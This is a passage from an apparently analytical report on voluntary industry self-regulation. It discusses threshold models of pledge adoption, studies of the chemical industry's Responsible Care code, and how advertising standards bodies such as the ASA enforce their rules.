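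This is encouraging for small firms, but the one-third figure comes from norms that eventually succeeded. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms never reach a tipping point and that nobody has a good theory of when they will. A startup may not be able to wait eighty years, and if it publishes bad safety figures it may lose customers to a competitor that publishes none, a risk New Zealand did not face when it let women vote.

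Who adopts the norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. Britain and France were critical to a ban on land mines because they made them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. In a consumer market, the critical firms are those with most of the customers, so a third of firms could adopt a practice without protecting many people.

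Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and a startup's founder has only a small company that may run out of money. A founder who wants the practice to outlive the company would do well to hand it to a campaign group, a professional association or a standards body.

### Copying when nobody knows the right answer

Firms also copy one another when they are unsure what to do. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) tried to explain why organisations in the same field become so alike. The Stanford Graduate School of Business feature *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* describes one of the observations behind the article, that colourfully dressed students rushed into the bathrooms before job interviews and came out in sober business clothes.

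DiMaggio and Powell describe three ways organisations become alike. They give in to pressure from those they depend on, such as governments or large customers. They imitate others when their goals are ambiguous or they don't understand their technology well. And they adopt the standards of the professions they hire from.

Larger competitors are most likely to imitate a small firm in a new industry, where nobody knows what a responsible company should publish. If a large company's managers have to write a safety report quickly, they may well start from the only one that exists. But organisations tend to copy those they consider successful, and they may not see a startup with few customers that way. A small firm may have more influence through employees who leave for larger companies. Engineers trained to publish incident figures may regard doing so as ordinary good practice and expect their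 new employer to do the same.

### Why one pledge spreads and another stalls

Most of these routes become easier as more firms disclose. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied decisions that depend on how many others have acted, using a crowd that might riot as the main example. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

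In a hypothetical industry of ten firms, one will publish its safety figures whatever the others do, a second will publish once one other firm has, a third once two have, and so on up to a firm that waits for all nine others. The first firm publishes, which prompts the second to publish. Those two prompt the third, and this continues until all ten have published.

If one threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the rest stay the same, the first firm still publishes, but no others follow because each is waiting for at least two firms to publish.

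According to Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020), every firm joins if and only if, at every stage, the number of firms whose threshold has been met is greater than the number already acting.

| Firms already publishing | Thresholds met: 0, 1, 2, 3 ... 9 | Thresholds met: 0, 2, 2, 3 ... 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

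The altered industry fails the condition only in the row where one firm publishes. If a second firm published for any reason, the remaining eight would follow.

The average threshold is 4.5 in one industry and 4.6 in the other, so a survey of firms' average willingness would barely distinguish them. An observer also couldn't infer how willing the firms were from the outcome. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing one crowd as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. Similarly, a pledge that nobody follows does not prove that competitors oppose disclosure.

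To predict whether a pledge will spread, we need to know which firm would move next and what it is waiting for. If an industry had ten firms that would each publish as soon as one other did, none would publish unless some firm went first. A small firm's pledge would be most valuable in such an industry, because it would prompt all the others to publish at once.

The model so far counts every firm equally, but it can also account for a firm's standing. Granovetter makes the same adjustment for people who give more weight to their friends than to strangers. If competitors count a small pioneer as half a firm, the firm waiting for one other will not publish, and the sequence that reached all ten stops at one. If they count it as two, perhaps because its founders are respected in the field, the gap in the altered industry no longer stops the sequence and all ten publish.

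Chance may also help. Macy and Evtushenko let people occasionally act before others had met their threshold, or fail to act afterwards. Among companies, this might happen when a new chief executive likes the idea. In groups of 100 or 1,000, a little randomness let the behaviour spread despite gaps between thresholds, and eventually everyone joined. Groups of ten remained unpredictable because they have fewer people who might act by chance and are more likely to have large gaps. Many consumer markets have about ten important competitors, so it is hard to predict with much confidence whether a pledge will spread in one of them.

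A practice can collapse through the same steps. Suppose all ten firms with thresholds from 0 to 9 are publishing and the pioneer goes bankrupt. Each remaining firm now sees only eight others publishing. The firm that needs nine others therefore stops, which leaves too few for the firm that needs eight, and so on until nobody publishes. If a second firm had been willing to publish alone, and the other thresholds had run only from 1 to 8, all nine remaining firms would have continued. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a similar danger among leading AI developers, which can revise their safety commitments unilaterally. When one weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

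### When a pledge delays a law

A pledge can also make a law less likely. Getting a law passed takes time and money, and firms can make that effort seem unnecessary by improving somewhat on their own. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this in 2000 and, according to Puller, found evidence consistent with it in data on toxic chemical releases.

Suppose a product will injure 1,000 people over ten years. A law would prevent 600 of the injuries, but campaigning for it would cost as much as the public would pay to prevent 300. If firms do nothing, the campaign is worthwhile. If firms voluntarily prevent 350 injuries, the law would prevent only 250 more, so the campaign is no longer worth its cost. The public is better off with the voluntary action, because 350 is more than the 300 it would have gained from the law after paying for the campaign.

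The result depends on firms preventing the 350 injuries. If they lose interest once the threat of a law has passed and prevent only 100, the public is worse off by the equivalent of 200 injuries. The public also loses if campaigners give up because they overestimate what firms are doing. This is a particular risk when firms promise to publish information and few people check whether their products became safer. Forestalling a law is therefore more likely to benefit the public when the law would be expensive to obtain, and when the voluntary measures work, last and cover most of the market.

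A small firm acting alone cannot meet the last condition. If it has 1 percent of the market and does everything the law would require, it prevents about 6 injuries in ten years. That is too few to justify dropping a bill, but larger companies may cite the pledge as evidence that the industry is solving the problem, or adopt a weaker version of it themselves. If either response delays the law by one year, about 60 injuries occur that the law would have prevented, ten times as many as the pledge prevents.

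Preventing a safety law can help or harm the public, depending on how strict the law is and which companies it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use, with the two sharing the revenue. In this model, a low safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than it would be with no standard, because the first company cuts its own spending on safety and leaves the second to reach the legal minimum. Standards for both companies, set slightly above what each would have chosen, make the product safer and can leave both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

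It is hard to tell from timing alone whether a firm was trying to prevent a law or encourage one. Denicolò notes that firms often exceed existing standards shortly before governments tighten them. These firms may have shown that the new standard was feasible, or they may have tried to prevent it and failed. Their lobbying is a better clue, because a firm that expects to gain from a law may ask for it, while a firm trying to prevent the law is unlikely to. If a small firm publishes its figures and asks regulators to require the same of everyone, it is harder for competitors to cite its pledge as a reason to delay regulation.

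## Did Responsible Care make chemical plants cleaner and safer?

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, does not seem to have made its American members' plants cleaner, and it may have left them dirtier than they would otherwise have been. It may have prevented serious accidents, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The code probably helped the industry's reputation most. After it began, an accident at one member's plant did less damage to the share prices of other chemical companies.

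### How the code began

In the early 1980s Dow Canada measured public opinion at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself. People farther away judged Dow by their opinion of the chemical industry, so its conduct at its own plants made almost no difference to them. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace the programme to this discovery, which convinced Dow and several other companies that they could restore their reputation only by acting together.

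In 1979 the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a nonbinding one-page statement of good intentions. A dozen members signed it publicly in 1983, which prompted the association to ask the others to sign. Several balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement to decide whether a company had taken proper care before an accident. All the members committed to it only after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984 and the association made commitment a condition of membership.

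The association turned the statement into six codes with 152 requirements, which members had three years to meet. Large companies helped small ones install the controls they needed, despite some initial unease about helping competitors. From 1993 members had to report their emissions, and in 1994 the association introduced reviews by teams that included industry experts, a member of its outside advisory panel and a local resident.

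By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of the programme, and Canadian mining, electricity and forestry associations had partly based their own programmes on it. Canada's chemical industry, with about 70 companies, had set an example for much larger ones. However, most of its plants were branches of foreign companies, and chemical firms elsewhere were losing public trust for the same reasons. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether large firms would copy a small one.

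The American Chemistry Council, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Members had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Each firm assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Firms chose their own targets, and nobody outside the firm had to check whether it met them.

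### Whether gentle pressure is enough

The American association's policy was to expel any member that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

King and Lenox saw this as a chance to settle an old argument. Many economists expected a code without penalties to fail, because of adverse selection and because members would do the paperwork and skip the expensive work. Other scholars thought members would comply anyway, because executives dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers, may come to believe in the code, and can learn cheaper ways to cut waste from one another.

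Canada's experience gives the second group some support. Chief executives met every three months in regional groups to compare progress. Brian Wastle, who ran the programme for the association, said that companies so disliked admitting failure in front of the others that only one had ever withdrawn because it did not meet the minimum standards. The association did ask one member to leave, for neglecting its duties to consult the public. Moffet and colleagues write that keeping an offender damages the programme's credibility, but the association hesitated to expel more members because the others would lose their influence over an expelled company and still suffer if it had an accident.

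The Canadian evidence comes mostly from interviews and from the industry association itself. Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. But government reporting rules, legal limits on some chemicals and a separate government programme also contributed. The association's members had more than 90 percent of Canada's chemical manufacturing capacity, so researchers had hardly any similar non-members to compare them with, whereas there were plenty in the United States.

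### Emissions while firms assessed themselves

King and Lenox assembled data on 3,606 American plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the association in 1990 and 160 in 1996, although they owned about a third of the plants. The code has not spread much further since. Charlotte Bertrand, a senior director at the association, told Congress that it had more than 150 member companies. By number of firms, Responsible Care has never come close to being normal practice in the American chemical industry.

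King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. They based the weights on the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency rules, which is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for mild ones such as isopropyl alcohol. A pound of the most toxic chemicals therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those typical that year for a plant of its size in the same line of business.

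Members' higher emissions on this measure fit the economists' theory, but most of the first members probably had not joined to hide behind the code, because it applied automatically to companies already in the trade association. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join in later years, or that clean ones left to avoid being associated with them.

The study's results on improvement depend on the model. In one, members improved more slowly than non-members. The other, a fixed-effects model, compares each firm only with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between firms. Its estimate was also unfavourable to members, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and it relies only on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Neither model explains much of the variation in emissions, partly because a plant's emissions tend to drop suddenly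 when it installs new equipment and then stay flat for years.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After the code began, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have affected non-members more than members, perhaps because campaigners and regulators turned their attention to firms that had not joined. If so, the code raised the standard for companies that never signed it. But anything else that pushed non-members to improve after 1990 would have produced the same pattern.

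Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubted both models. The first did not correct for the fact that firms chose whether to join. The second relied on few firms joining or leaving and on a poor measure of output, since a plant whose production had fallen by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80 on the official form.

The final version of their own study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. For firms with several plants, they used conditions at sister plants as the instrument, as in the earlier example of Dow in New Jersey and Louisiana. For the full sample, which included single-plant firms, the instruments were whether a firm had belonged to the association before the code existed and how common membership was in its line of business.

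Researchers found that joining Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, and its pollution per employee by 15.1 percent, compared with similar plants outside the code. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase in toxicity-weighted pollution offset more than three and a half years of progress.

This result is strange because the code told members to keep reducing their waste. King and Lenox suggest that membership may work like insurance. After a spill, a member can point to the code as proof that it took the environment seriously. Outsiders then put less pressure on the company, so it has less reason to spend money on prevention.

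The increase may also be partly due to how the study measured production. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had no data on each plant's output, so they used the number of employees instead. If members' plants increased production faster than staff, their total pollution and their pollution per employee would both rise even if they emitted no more per tonne of product. The studies give good reason to think the self-assessed code failed to cut emissions, but weaker reason to think it increased them.

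### Why accidents might be different

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about accidents. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. For accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the code, the estimated reduction was 85.9 percent.

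The presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* shows how much the result depends on the model. It counts accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

| | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members' plants, actual | 1.12 |
| Members' plants, actual | 1.59 |
| Members' plants, model's estimate with the code | 1.32 |
| Members' plants, model's estimate without the code | 4.31 |

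Members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants. The code appears to have reduced accidents only because the model estimates that, without it, members' plants would have had almost four times as many as non-members' plants. Members tended to be in dirtier lines of business, so some of that gap is believable. But the estimate implies that the code prevented about 237 accidents at plants that had about 126.

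The estimate is also imprecise. If the code had no effect, chance alone would produce a result this strong more than one time in twenty, so many researchers would not consider it statistically significant. The estimated effect on fatal accidents was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched members' plants with non-members' plants that looked similar in the data. With matching, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 30 percent. The result still suggests that the code reduced accidents, and it may understate the benefit if members' plants were more dangerous in ways the data do not show. They estimate that even this smaller reduction would avoid losses of about $180 million a year.

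The larger estimate relies on an instrument that is open to question. Federal rules required plants to install strict controls on certain hazardous air pollutants. Companies that had to cut these pollutants anyway joined the code more often because joining cost them little extra. The economists rightly point out that a device that burns off waste gas does not stop a worker falling or a reactor overheating, but a company that has to rebuild part of a plant might also make it safer. The estimated effect of the code would then include an improvement that the law had caused.

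Still, a code could plausibly do more about accidents than about pollution. Accidents cost a company money through lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, while many of the pollutants in the federal database were unregulated, so cutting them didn't bring similar savings. Preventing accidents may also be cheaper. Managers can do a lot by paying attention and correcting mistakes, and workers have good reason to cooperate, whereas cutting pollution often requires new equipment. Responsible Care made chief executives sign safety reports and discuss their records with each other, which may have reminded them that preventing accidents was already in their interest.

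### Outside audits

In 2002 the American association announced that members would have to hire independent auditors. According to Vidovic and colleagues, laws by then covered 75 percent of the activities in the original code, up from 13 percent in 1988, so membership no longer set a company apart. The audits started in 2005. Every member had to complete one by the end of 2007 and repeat it every three years.

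The auditors visit headquarters and individual plants to check that the company has a working system for setting environmental and safety goals and reviewing its progress. They do not require any particular level of emissions, so a plant with high emissions can pass if it manages them according to the rules.

In the published version of their emissions study, Vidovic and colleagues followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect under several assumptions about how members differed from other firms. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents either.

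Members had three years' notice of the audits. If they used that time to improve their plants, some of the benefit came before 2005, and comparing the years before and after would understate it. Serious accidents are also so rare that a modest improvement is hard to detect even with more than a thousand plants. Still, the findings make it unlikely that the audits had a large effect on pollution or safety.

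King and Lenox argued in 2000 that a code like this probably needs penalties imposed by outsiders who know what the firms are doing. They pointed to American nuclear power, where the industry's own safety institute seems to have reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer companies to supervise, and those companies competed less fiercely. It also had the backing of a powerful regulator. Twice it gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

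The audits therefore did not really test this idea, because the outside auditors examined procedures, and a company that passed despite poor results had little to fear. The association seems to have become somewhat stricter in these years, since it reportedly disciplined some members for lax behaviour.

### An industry's shared reputation

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) tested whether chemical companies suffer for one another's mistakes. They studied 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and excluded Bhopal because it was so extreme. They then followed the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each accident, and subtracted the change they would have expected given how the whole market moved.

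A company that had an accident lost 1 percent of its value on average. Other companies in the same line of business lost about 0.3 percent before Bhopal, about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care in the United States, and almost nothing afterwards.

Even small percentage losses add up across an industry. Suppose the company responsible for an accident and ten competitors are each worth $10 billion. At the loss rates from the years after Bhopal, the company responsible would lose $100 million and its competitors would lose $1.1 billion in total. No single firm has enough at stake to prevent every accident that would hurt the others, so they have a reason to act together.

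To check whether memories of Bhopal had simply faded by the 1990s, Barnett and King added the time since the disaster to their models, but it explained little. They also found that the improvement came from accidents at members' plants, which harmed other companies less than before. Members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident. The code therefore benefited the whole industry, including companies that had paid nothing towards it.

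Barnett and King think this happened because of communication. The code made companies open their plants to visitors, talk to local officials and explain the risks in advance, so investors learned less that was new and frightening from an accident. The researchers did not observe any of this communication directly. Their idea would explain how the code could protect the industry's reputation without cutting pollution, but it leaves open whether investors were right to be calmer. Members' plants may have been safer, or the companies may only have been better at public relations, in which case the code led people to worry less about a danger that remained.

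Responsible Care did not win over the general public. In a 1999 Canadian survey, people still rated the industry no better than fair at protecting health and the environment. Even among the industry's own American employees, 35 percent still did not know what the code was by 1995.

### What members gained

If non-members had the same protection from other firms' accidents, companies needed some other reason to join. One was probably more lenient treatment by regulators. According to *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018), members had fewer planned inspections from the US workplace safety agency than other firms, and possibly easier ones. Planned inspections are a good test because a recent accident or complaint does not trigger them. Members did not have fewer inspections overall.

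Whether the agency was right to go easier on members depends on the disputed accident figures. If the code cut accidents by more than two thirds, inspectors could reasonably spend their time elsewhere. If it did little, they were giving companies credit for joining an association whose plants had more accidents than average.

In 1995, Tioxide, then a member, received the largest penalty imposed under Canadian federal environmental law up to that time. Environmental campaigners cited the case as evidence that officials should not treat membership as a sign of good behaviour. They also objected that the association was using the programme's success to argue against stronger environmental laws.

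Courts can make a code matter for firms that never signed it. When Canadian judges decide whether a polluter took reasonable care, they consider what is usual in its industry. Moffet and colleagues therefore expected courts to hold chemical companies to something like the standard of Responsible Care, and thought a company that left the association would have trouble explaining itself to a judge. This would meet the definition of a norm, because staying out would put a firm at a disadvantage. But in 1996, when an Alberta court approved a settlement with a polluter that had applied to join the association, the terms required certification under the international ISO 14001 standard rather than Responsible Care.

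### The association's own figures

The American Chemistry Council still publishes favourable results every year. Its *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that since 2017 members have reduced their sulphur oxide emissions by 39 percent, nitrogen oxides by 15 percent and greenhouse gases by 14 percent, all relative to output or a similar measure of activity. Hazardous air pollutants fell by 6 percent, which is less than 1 percent a year. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that employees' recorded injuries and illnesses fell by 26 percent over the same period.

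These figures have no comparison group of similar plants outside the association, so they cannot show whether the code contributed anything. The American Chemistry Council says that members are three times safer than the chemical business as a whole and five times safer than manufacturing, but those comparisons are subject to the selection problem. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, non-members did better in the raw comparison, although the data cover only serious accidents and end in 2001.

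Figures like these are practical for the association to publish because they are easier to understand than a proper estimate. They still show that members as a group are not getting worse, and a company whose injury rate has risen since 2017 can see from them that it is falling behind.

### What carries over to one small firm

Dow, one of the best-known chemical companies in Canada, could not escape its industry's reputation by behaving well. A small chemical company that publishes its safety record on its own has even less chance of doing so. A small consumer business may do better if its customers hear about its record, because they deal with it directly and can form an opinion of it, as Dow's closest neighbours did.

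The failure to cut emissions is limited evidence against transparency pledges, because Responsible Care mainly called for procedures and added little to what outsiders could learn about a plant's pollution. American members' emissions were already public through the Toxics Release Inventory. By contrast, a small firm that publishes injuries or errors nobody else could have counted gives outsiders new information to act on.

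The favourable result on accidents might carry over in part to a firm that makes a pledge alone. A chief executive who has promised to publish accident numbers every three months has to find them out, and may start to ask why they are not lower. But executives in Responsible Care also had to answer to their competitors at meetings, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran thought that this pressure mattered. A firm acting alone has no such meetings, and no association to offer it training or help with the cost. Moffet and colleagues found that cost deterred small chemical companies from joining Responsible Care even when that help was available.

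Larger competitors may care more about a small firm's accidents than about its disclosures. In Barnett and King's data, accidents at companies with fewer assets hurt other companies' share prices more. All of these companies were publicly traded, so the small ones were not startups. But if the pattern extends to smaller firms, large companies have a financial reason to want those firms to be safe and to explain any accidents well.

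That could lead the large companies to write a common code, perhaps modeled on a small firm that already publishes its record. But they might leave out the most useful part, the results for each company. The Canadian association's annual emissions reports gave combined totals for all members, so readers could see that the industry was improving but not which company was worst.

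## What do advertising standards bodies achieve?

Advertising standards bodies usually get a company to change an ad once they have ruled against it, even if the company never agreed to their rules. They have more trouble getting thousands of firms to follow a rule before anyone complains. The codes that food and alcohol companies wrote for their own advertising have mostly disappointed independent researchers. The British advertising body names the companies that break its rules, whereas the Canadian chemical association published only combined totals.

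### How the British system works

The British advertising industry created the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) in 1961 to write a code, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) in 1962 to apply it. Companies fund the system through a 0.1 percent levy on the advertising space they buy. According to the ASA, the industry does not judge the cases itself. The code forbids ads that mislead, harm or offend people, and much of it repeats consumer law.

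Anyone can complain to the ASA about an ad. According to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*, the ASA resolved more than 40,000 complaints about 25,397 ads that year. The ASA's *2025 complaints and cases in context* shows that it investigated 3,177 of those ads, about one in eight, and settled most of them informally. It opened 383 formal investigations and ruled against the advertiser, at least in part, in 279. It publishes its formal rulings.

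If an advertiser ignores a ruling, CAP can advise its members, which include media companies, to stop selling it space. The ASA can name the company on a web page that appears when customers search for it, ask search engines to remove its paid ads, and buy search ads of its own to warn people. As a last resort, it can refer the company to Trading Standards, the local officials who enforce consumer law. The ASA (2020) told the government that it had taken follow-up action in about 30,000 cases of misleading advertising between 2014 and 2018, and had referred only 68 companies to Trading Standards.

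Television and radio ads are regulated slightly differently. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, policed them itself until November 2004, when it contracted the daily work out to the ASA. The UK government's *Regulation of advertising in the media* describes this arrangement to policymakers as a "one stop shop". Ofcom still has legal responsibility and approves major changes to the broadcast code, and the ASA can refer broadcasters to Ofcom.

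Broadcasters need a licence from Ofcom and must check ads before showing them, but nobody does this for a company's website. In 2025 the ASA investigated 71 of the 4,276 broadcast ads that people complained about, compared with 3,124 of the 21,253 non-broadcast ads. The advance checks probably explain some of the gap. Complaints about broadcast ads are also less often about false claims and more often about offence.

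### Advertisers that never agreed to the rules

The code applies equally to a florist who has never heard of it. The ASA's power over her comes partly from British broadcasters, publishers and online platforms, which have agreed to remove ads that break the rules. If she wants to advertise on Instagram, she has to accept this even if she disagrees with the code. A small firm's pledge does not, on its own, have this backing from the media.

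Gatekeepers have less control over what a company writes on its own website, which the ASA has covered since 2011. The ASA relies on bad publicity and the law there. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading advertising by any business, and the authorities normally let the ASA deal with a problem before they go to court.

In 2018, for example, the ASA warned all 150 British practitioners of CEASE therapy, a form of homeopathy sold as a treatment for autism, to stop claiming that it worked. It then checked a sample of their ads and referred the worst offenders to Trading Standards. The ASA says that compliance rose, though it gives no figures.

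Membership matters more where a standards body lacks this kind of support. Mahomedy, Nzimande and Goldstein (2026), in *Effectiveness of advertising complaint mechanisms in South Africa*, explain that South Africa's Advertising Regulatory Board, an industry body, mainly has authority over its members. The Constitutional Court has confirmed that the board may also rule on non-members who submit to it voluntarily, but an advertiser that refuses may escape its binding decisions.

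In the United States, the advertising industry's National Advertising Division (NAD), founded in 1971 and now part of the non-profit BBB National Programs, judges whether national ads are truthful. Most cases begin when a competitor pays a fee to challenge an ad, although NAD also opens some itself. The advertiser has to produce its evidence, and either side can appeal NAD's decision to a review board. In April 2025, NAD recommended that Apple change or drop its claim that a set of AI features was "available now", because some of them were not. Apple disagreed with part of the finding but said it would comply.

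Companies can refuse to take part in an NAD case or reject its outcome, but NAD can then refer them to the FTC, much as the ASA refers companies to Trading Standards. The FTC does not have to agree with NAD and must build its own case before it can penalise anyone, so the referral works mainly as a threat. A small firm may find NAD harder to use than the ASA, which takes complaints for free.

### What a compliance rate measures

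The ASA says that 97 percent of advertisers comply with its rulings. The *ASA 2024 Annual Report* from its New Zealand counterpart gives a rate of 99 percent. But these figures cover only advertisers that the bodies have ruled against. Suppose 1,000 ads break the rules, people complain about 50 of them, and the standards body rules against 40. If 39 of those advertisers comply, the compliance rate is 97.5 percent, but 961 of the ads are still running.

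The ASA now uses AI to scan online advertising rather than relying only on complaints, and it processed nearly 60 million ads in 2025. It also used AI to screen nearly 6,000 alcohol ads from early 2025, and its experts reviewed any that looked doubtful. About 96 percent seemed to follow the rules. However, 48 percent of ads for alcohol-free drinks raised possible problems, often because they did not clearly state the alcohol content.

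### Influencers and the word "Ad"

Influencers, who earn money by promoting products on social media, are probably the closest thing in advertising to an industry of very small firms. Both the code and consumer law require them to make clear when a post is an ad. The ASA has been ruling on such posts for more than ten years and recommends the label "Ad", which costs nothing to add.

| Accounts the ASA checked | When | Ads with an adequate label |
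|---|---|---|
| 122 Instagram accounts | 2021 | 35% |
| The same 122 accounts | 2024 | 49% |
| Random sample of 212 Instagram and TikTok accounts | 2024 | 57% |
| Influencers posting travel ads on Instagram and TikTok | November 2025 | 20% |

The ASA's *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025) attributes part of the improvement among the 122 accounts to the ASA's monitoring. It warns that the two surveys are not strictly comparable, because the ASA checked posts by hand in 2021 and used AI to help in 2024. The random sample is a better guide to influencers in general, although it included only accounts with at least 50,000 followers. It may also overstate how many ads were adequately labelled, since the ASA counted a label as adequate whenever its past rulings left the matter unclear.

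The travel figure comes from the ASA's *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026). Of the 276 travel ads, 69 percent had no label, and others had labels such as "gifted" or "hosted", which the ASA had already ruled inadequate. The ASA chose travel because influencers in that sector had done badly in the previous survey, so the travel figure does not show that labelling in general has collapsed.

Some of this is due to ignorance, because new influencers may not know the rules. They also face little pressure from their followers. The ASA's *Consumer awareness and understanding of influencer marketing* found that many people were confident they could spot advertising but often failed to recognise it. Followers who don't realise that a post is an ad can't blame the influencer for not labelling it, just as customers seldom think worse of a company for publishing no safety figures.

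Labelling has therefore become at best a weak norm among influencers, despite a clear rule, a law and a regulator that looks for offenders. Small firms would have even less reason to follow others in publishing voluntary safety reports, which cost far more than a two-letter label.

### Competitors as complainants

Companies can also report one another. The ASA received 146,062 complaints between 2010 and 2014, and competitors made about 1 percent of them. Competitors' complaints rose almost tenfold over those years, perhaps because the ASA had begun to cover companies' own websites. Almost all of these complaints concerned misleading claims.

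The ASA upheld the complaint or the advertiser accepted it in 64 percent of cases brought by competitors, compared with 22 percent of complaints from the public. A company can often tell when a rival's claim is false, and it may have the data to prove it.

Most firms seldom used the system, however. Published rulings named 437 companies as complainants against a competitor, of which 353 appeared only once and 14 appeared five times or more. The telecoms companies BT, Virgin and Sky and the supermarkets Tesco and Asda were among both the most frequent complainants and the most frequent targets. They seem to have used complaints as another way to compete. This may have made their ads more accurate, but it also drew the ASA's attention to disputes between large companies.

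### Promises about advertising food to children

Food companies in many countries have promised to limit their advertising of unhealthy products to children. *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing* (Boyland, McGale and colleagues, 2022) examined 44 studies of such promises and of laws with the same aim. Compared with having no policy, laws had more good effects than bad, while voluntary measures had more bad effects than good. Four studies compared a law directly with a voluntary measure, and their results tended to favour the law.

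The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. Thirty-three studies measured children's exposure to food advertising with and without a policy, but only six had clear results, three good and three bad. All three bad results and two of the good ones concerned voluntary pledges. Boyland and colleagues counted the results in each direction because the studies measured effects too differently to combine. They rated the certainty of the evidence on exposure as very low.

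Many of the studies also have a selection problem. Fourteen simply compared companies that had signed a pledge with companies that had not, and a sweet manufacturer has more reason to sign a pledge about advertising to children than an olive oil producer.

Some comparisons between types of policy are useful for designing pledges. Where each company used its own definition of unhealthy food, four of 14 studies found a clear or possible reduction in exposure. Where companies had to use the same definitions for each type of food, seven of 14 did. These numbers are small, but a company that defines its own standard may be tempted to choose one it already meets.

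Britain has moved from the industry's code towards a law. Since January 2026, it has banned paid online ads for specific "less healthy" foods, and television ads for them before 9 p.m. The ASA helps administer the ban. Firms with fewer than 250 employees are exempt, but the older advertising rules still apply to them.

### Why so few complaints succeed

A code can also fail because the body that applies it reads it narrowly. Sing, Mackay and colleagues (2020), in *Food Advertising to Children in New Zealand*, studied 16 complaints about unhealthy food ads from 2017 to 2019. The industry's complaints board did not uphold 12. It fully upheld one under the children's code and three others only under the general advertising code.

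The children's code banned ads for such foods if they targeted children. The board considered whether the product appealed to children, whether the ad's style did, and whether children made up a significant proportion of the audience, which it defined as at least 25 percent. In practice, an ad counted as targeting children only if it met all three conditions. The same ad could therefore be allowed during a programme watched by 200,000 children and 800,000 adults but banned during one watched by 20,000 children and 40,000 adults, although the first programme reached ten times as many children.

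In another case the board considered a bus shelter ad that showed a schoolboy and a packet of teddy bear biscuits in a lunchbox. On appeal, it decided that the ad targeted parents. Sixteen complaints are too few to say much about the board in general, and the industry has since introduced new codes on children's advertising and on food.

Mahomedy and colleagues tested South Africa's system for handling advertising complaints by posing as members of the public. They chose nine ads from 112 they had seen or heard in Johannesburg and made 11 complaints to four organisations. They judged that none of the complaints had a satisfactory substantive outcome and that nine also had procedural problems. One email to the Advertising Regulatory Board went to its junk folder, and the board closed another case because the complainant had no link or screenshot.

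These results are less damaging to self-regulation than they sound. The researchers deliberately sent some complaints to the wrong organisation and included two ads that broke no rules. The longest delay came from a public authority, the City of Johannesburg, which had not replied about two alcohol billboards near schools after a year. The board also applied its code correctly to an alcohol ad on Saturday afternoon radio, since the code allows such ads from noon at weekends. Mahomedy and colleagues object that children are more likely to be listening then, which is a reasonable criticism of the rule.

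### Alcohol codes depend on the reader

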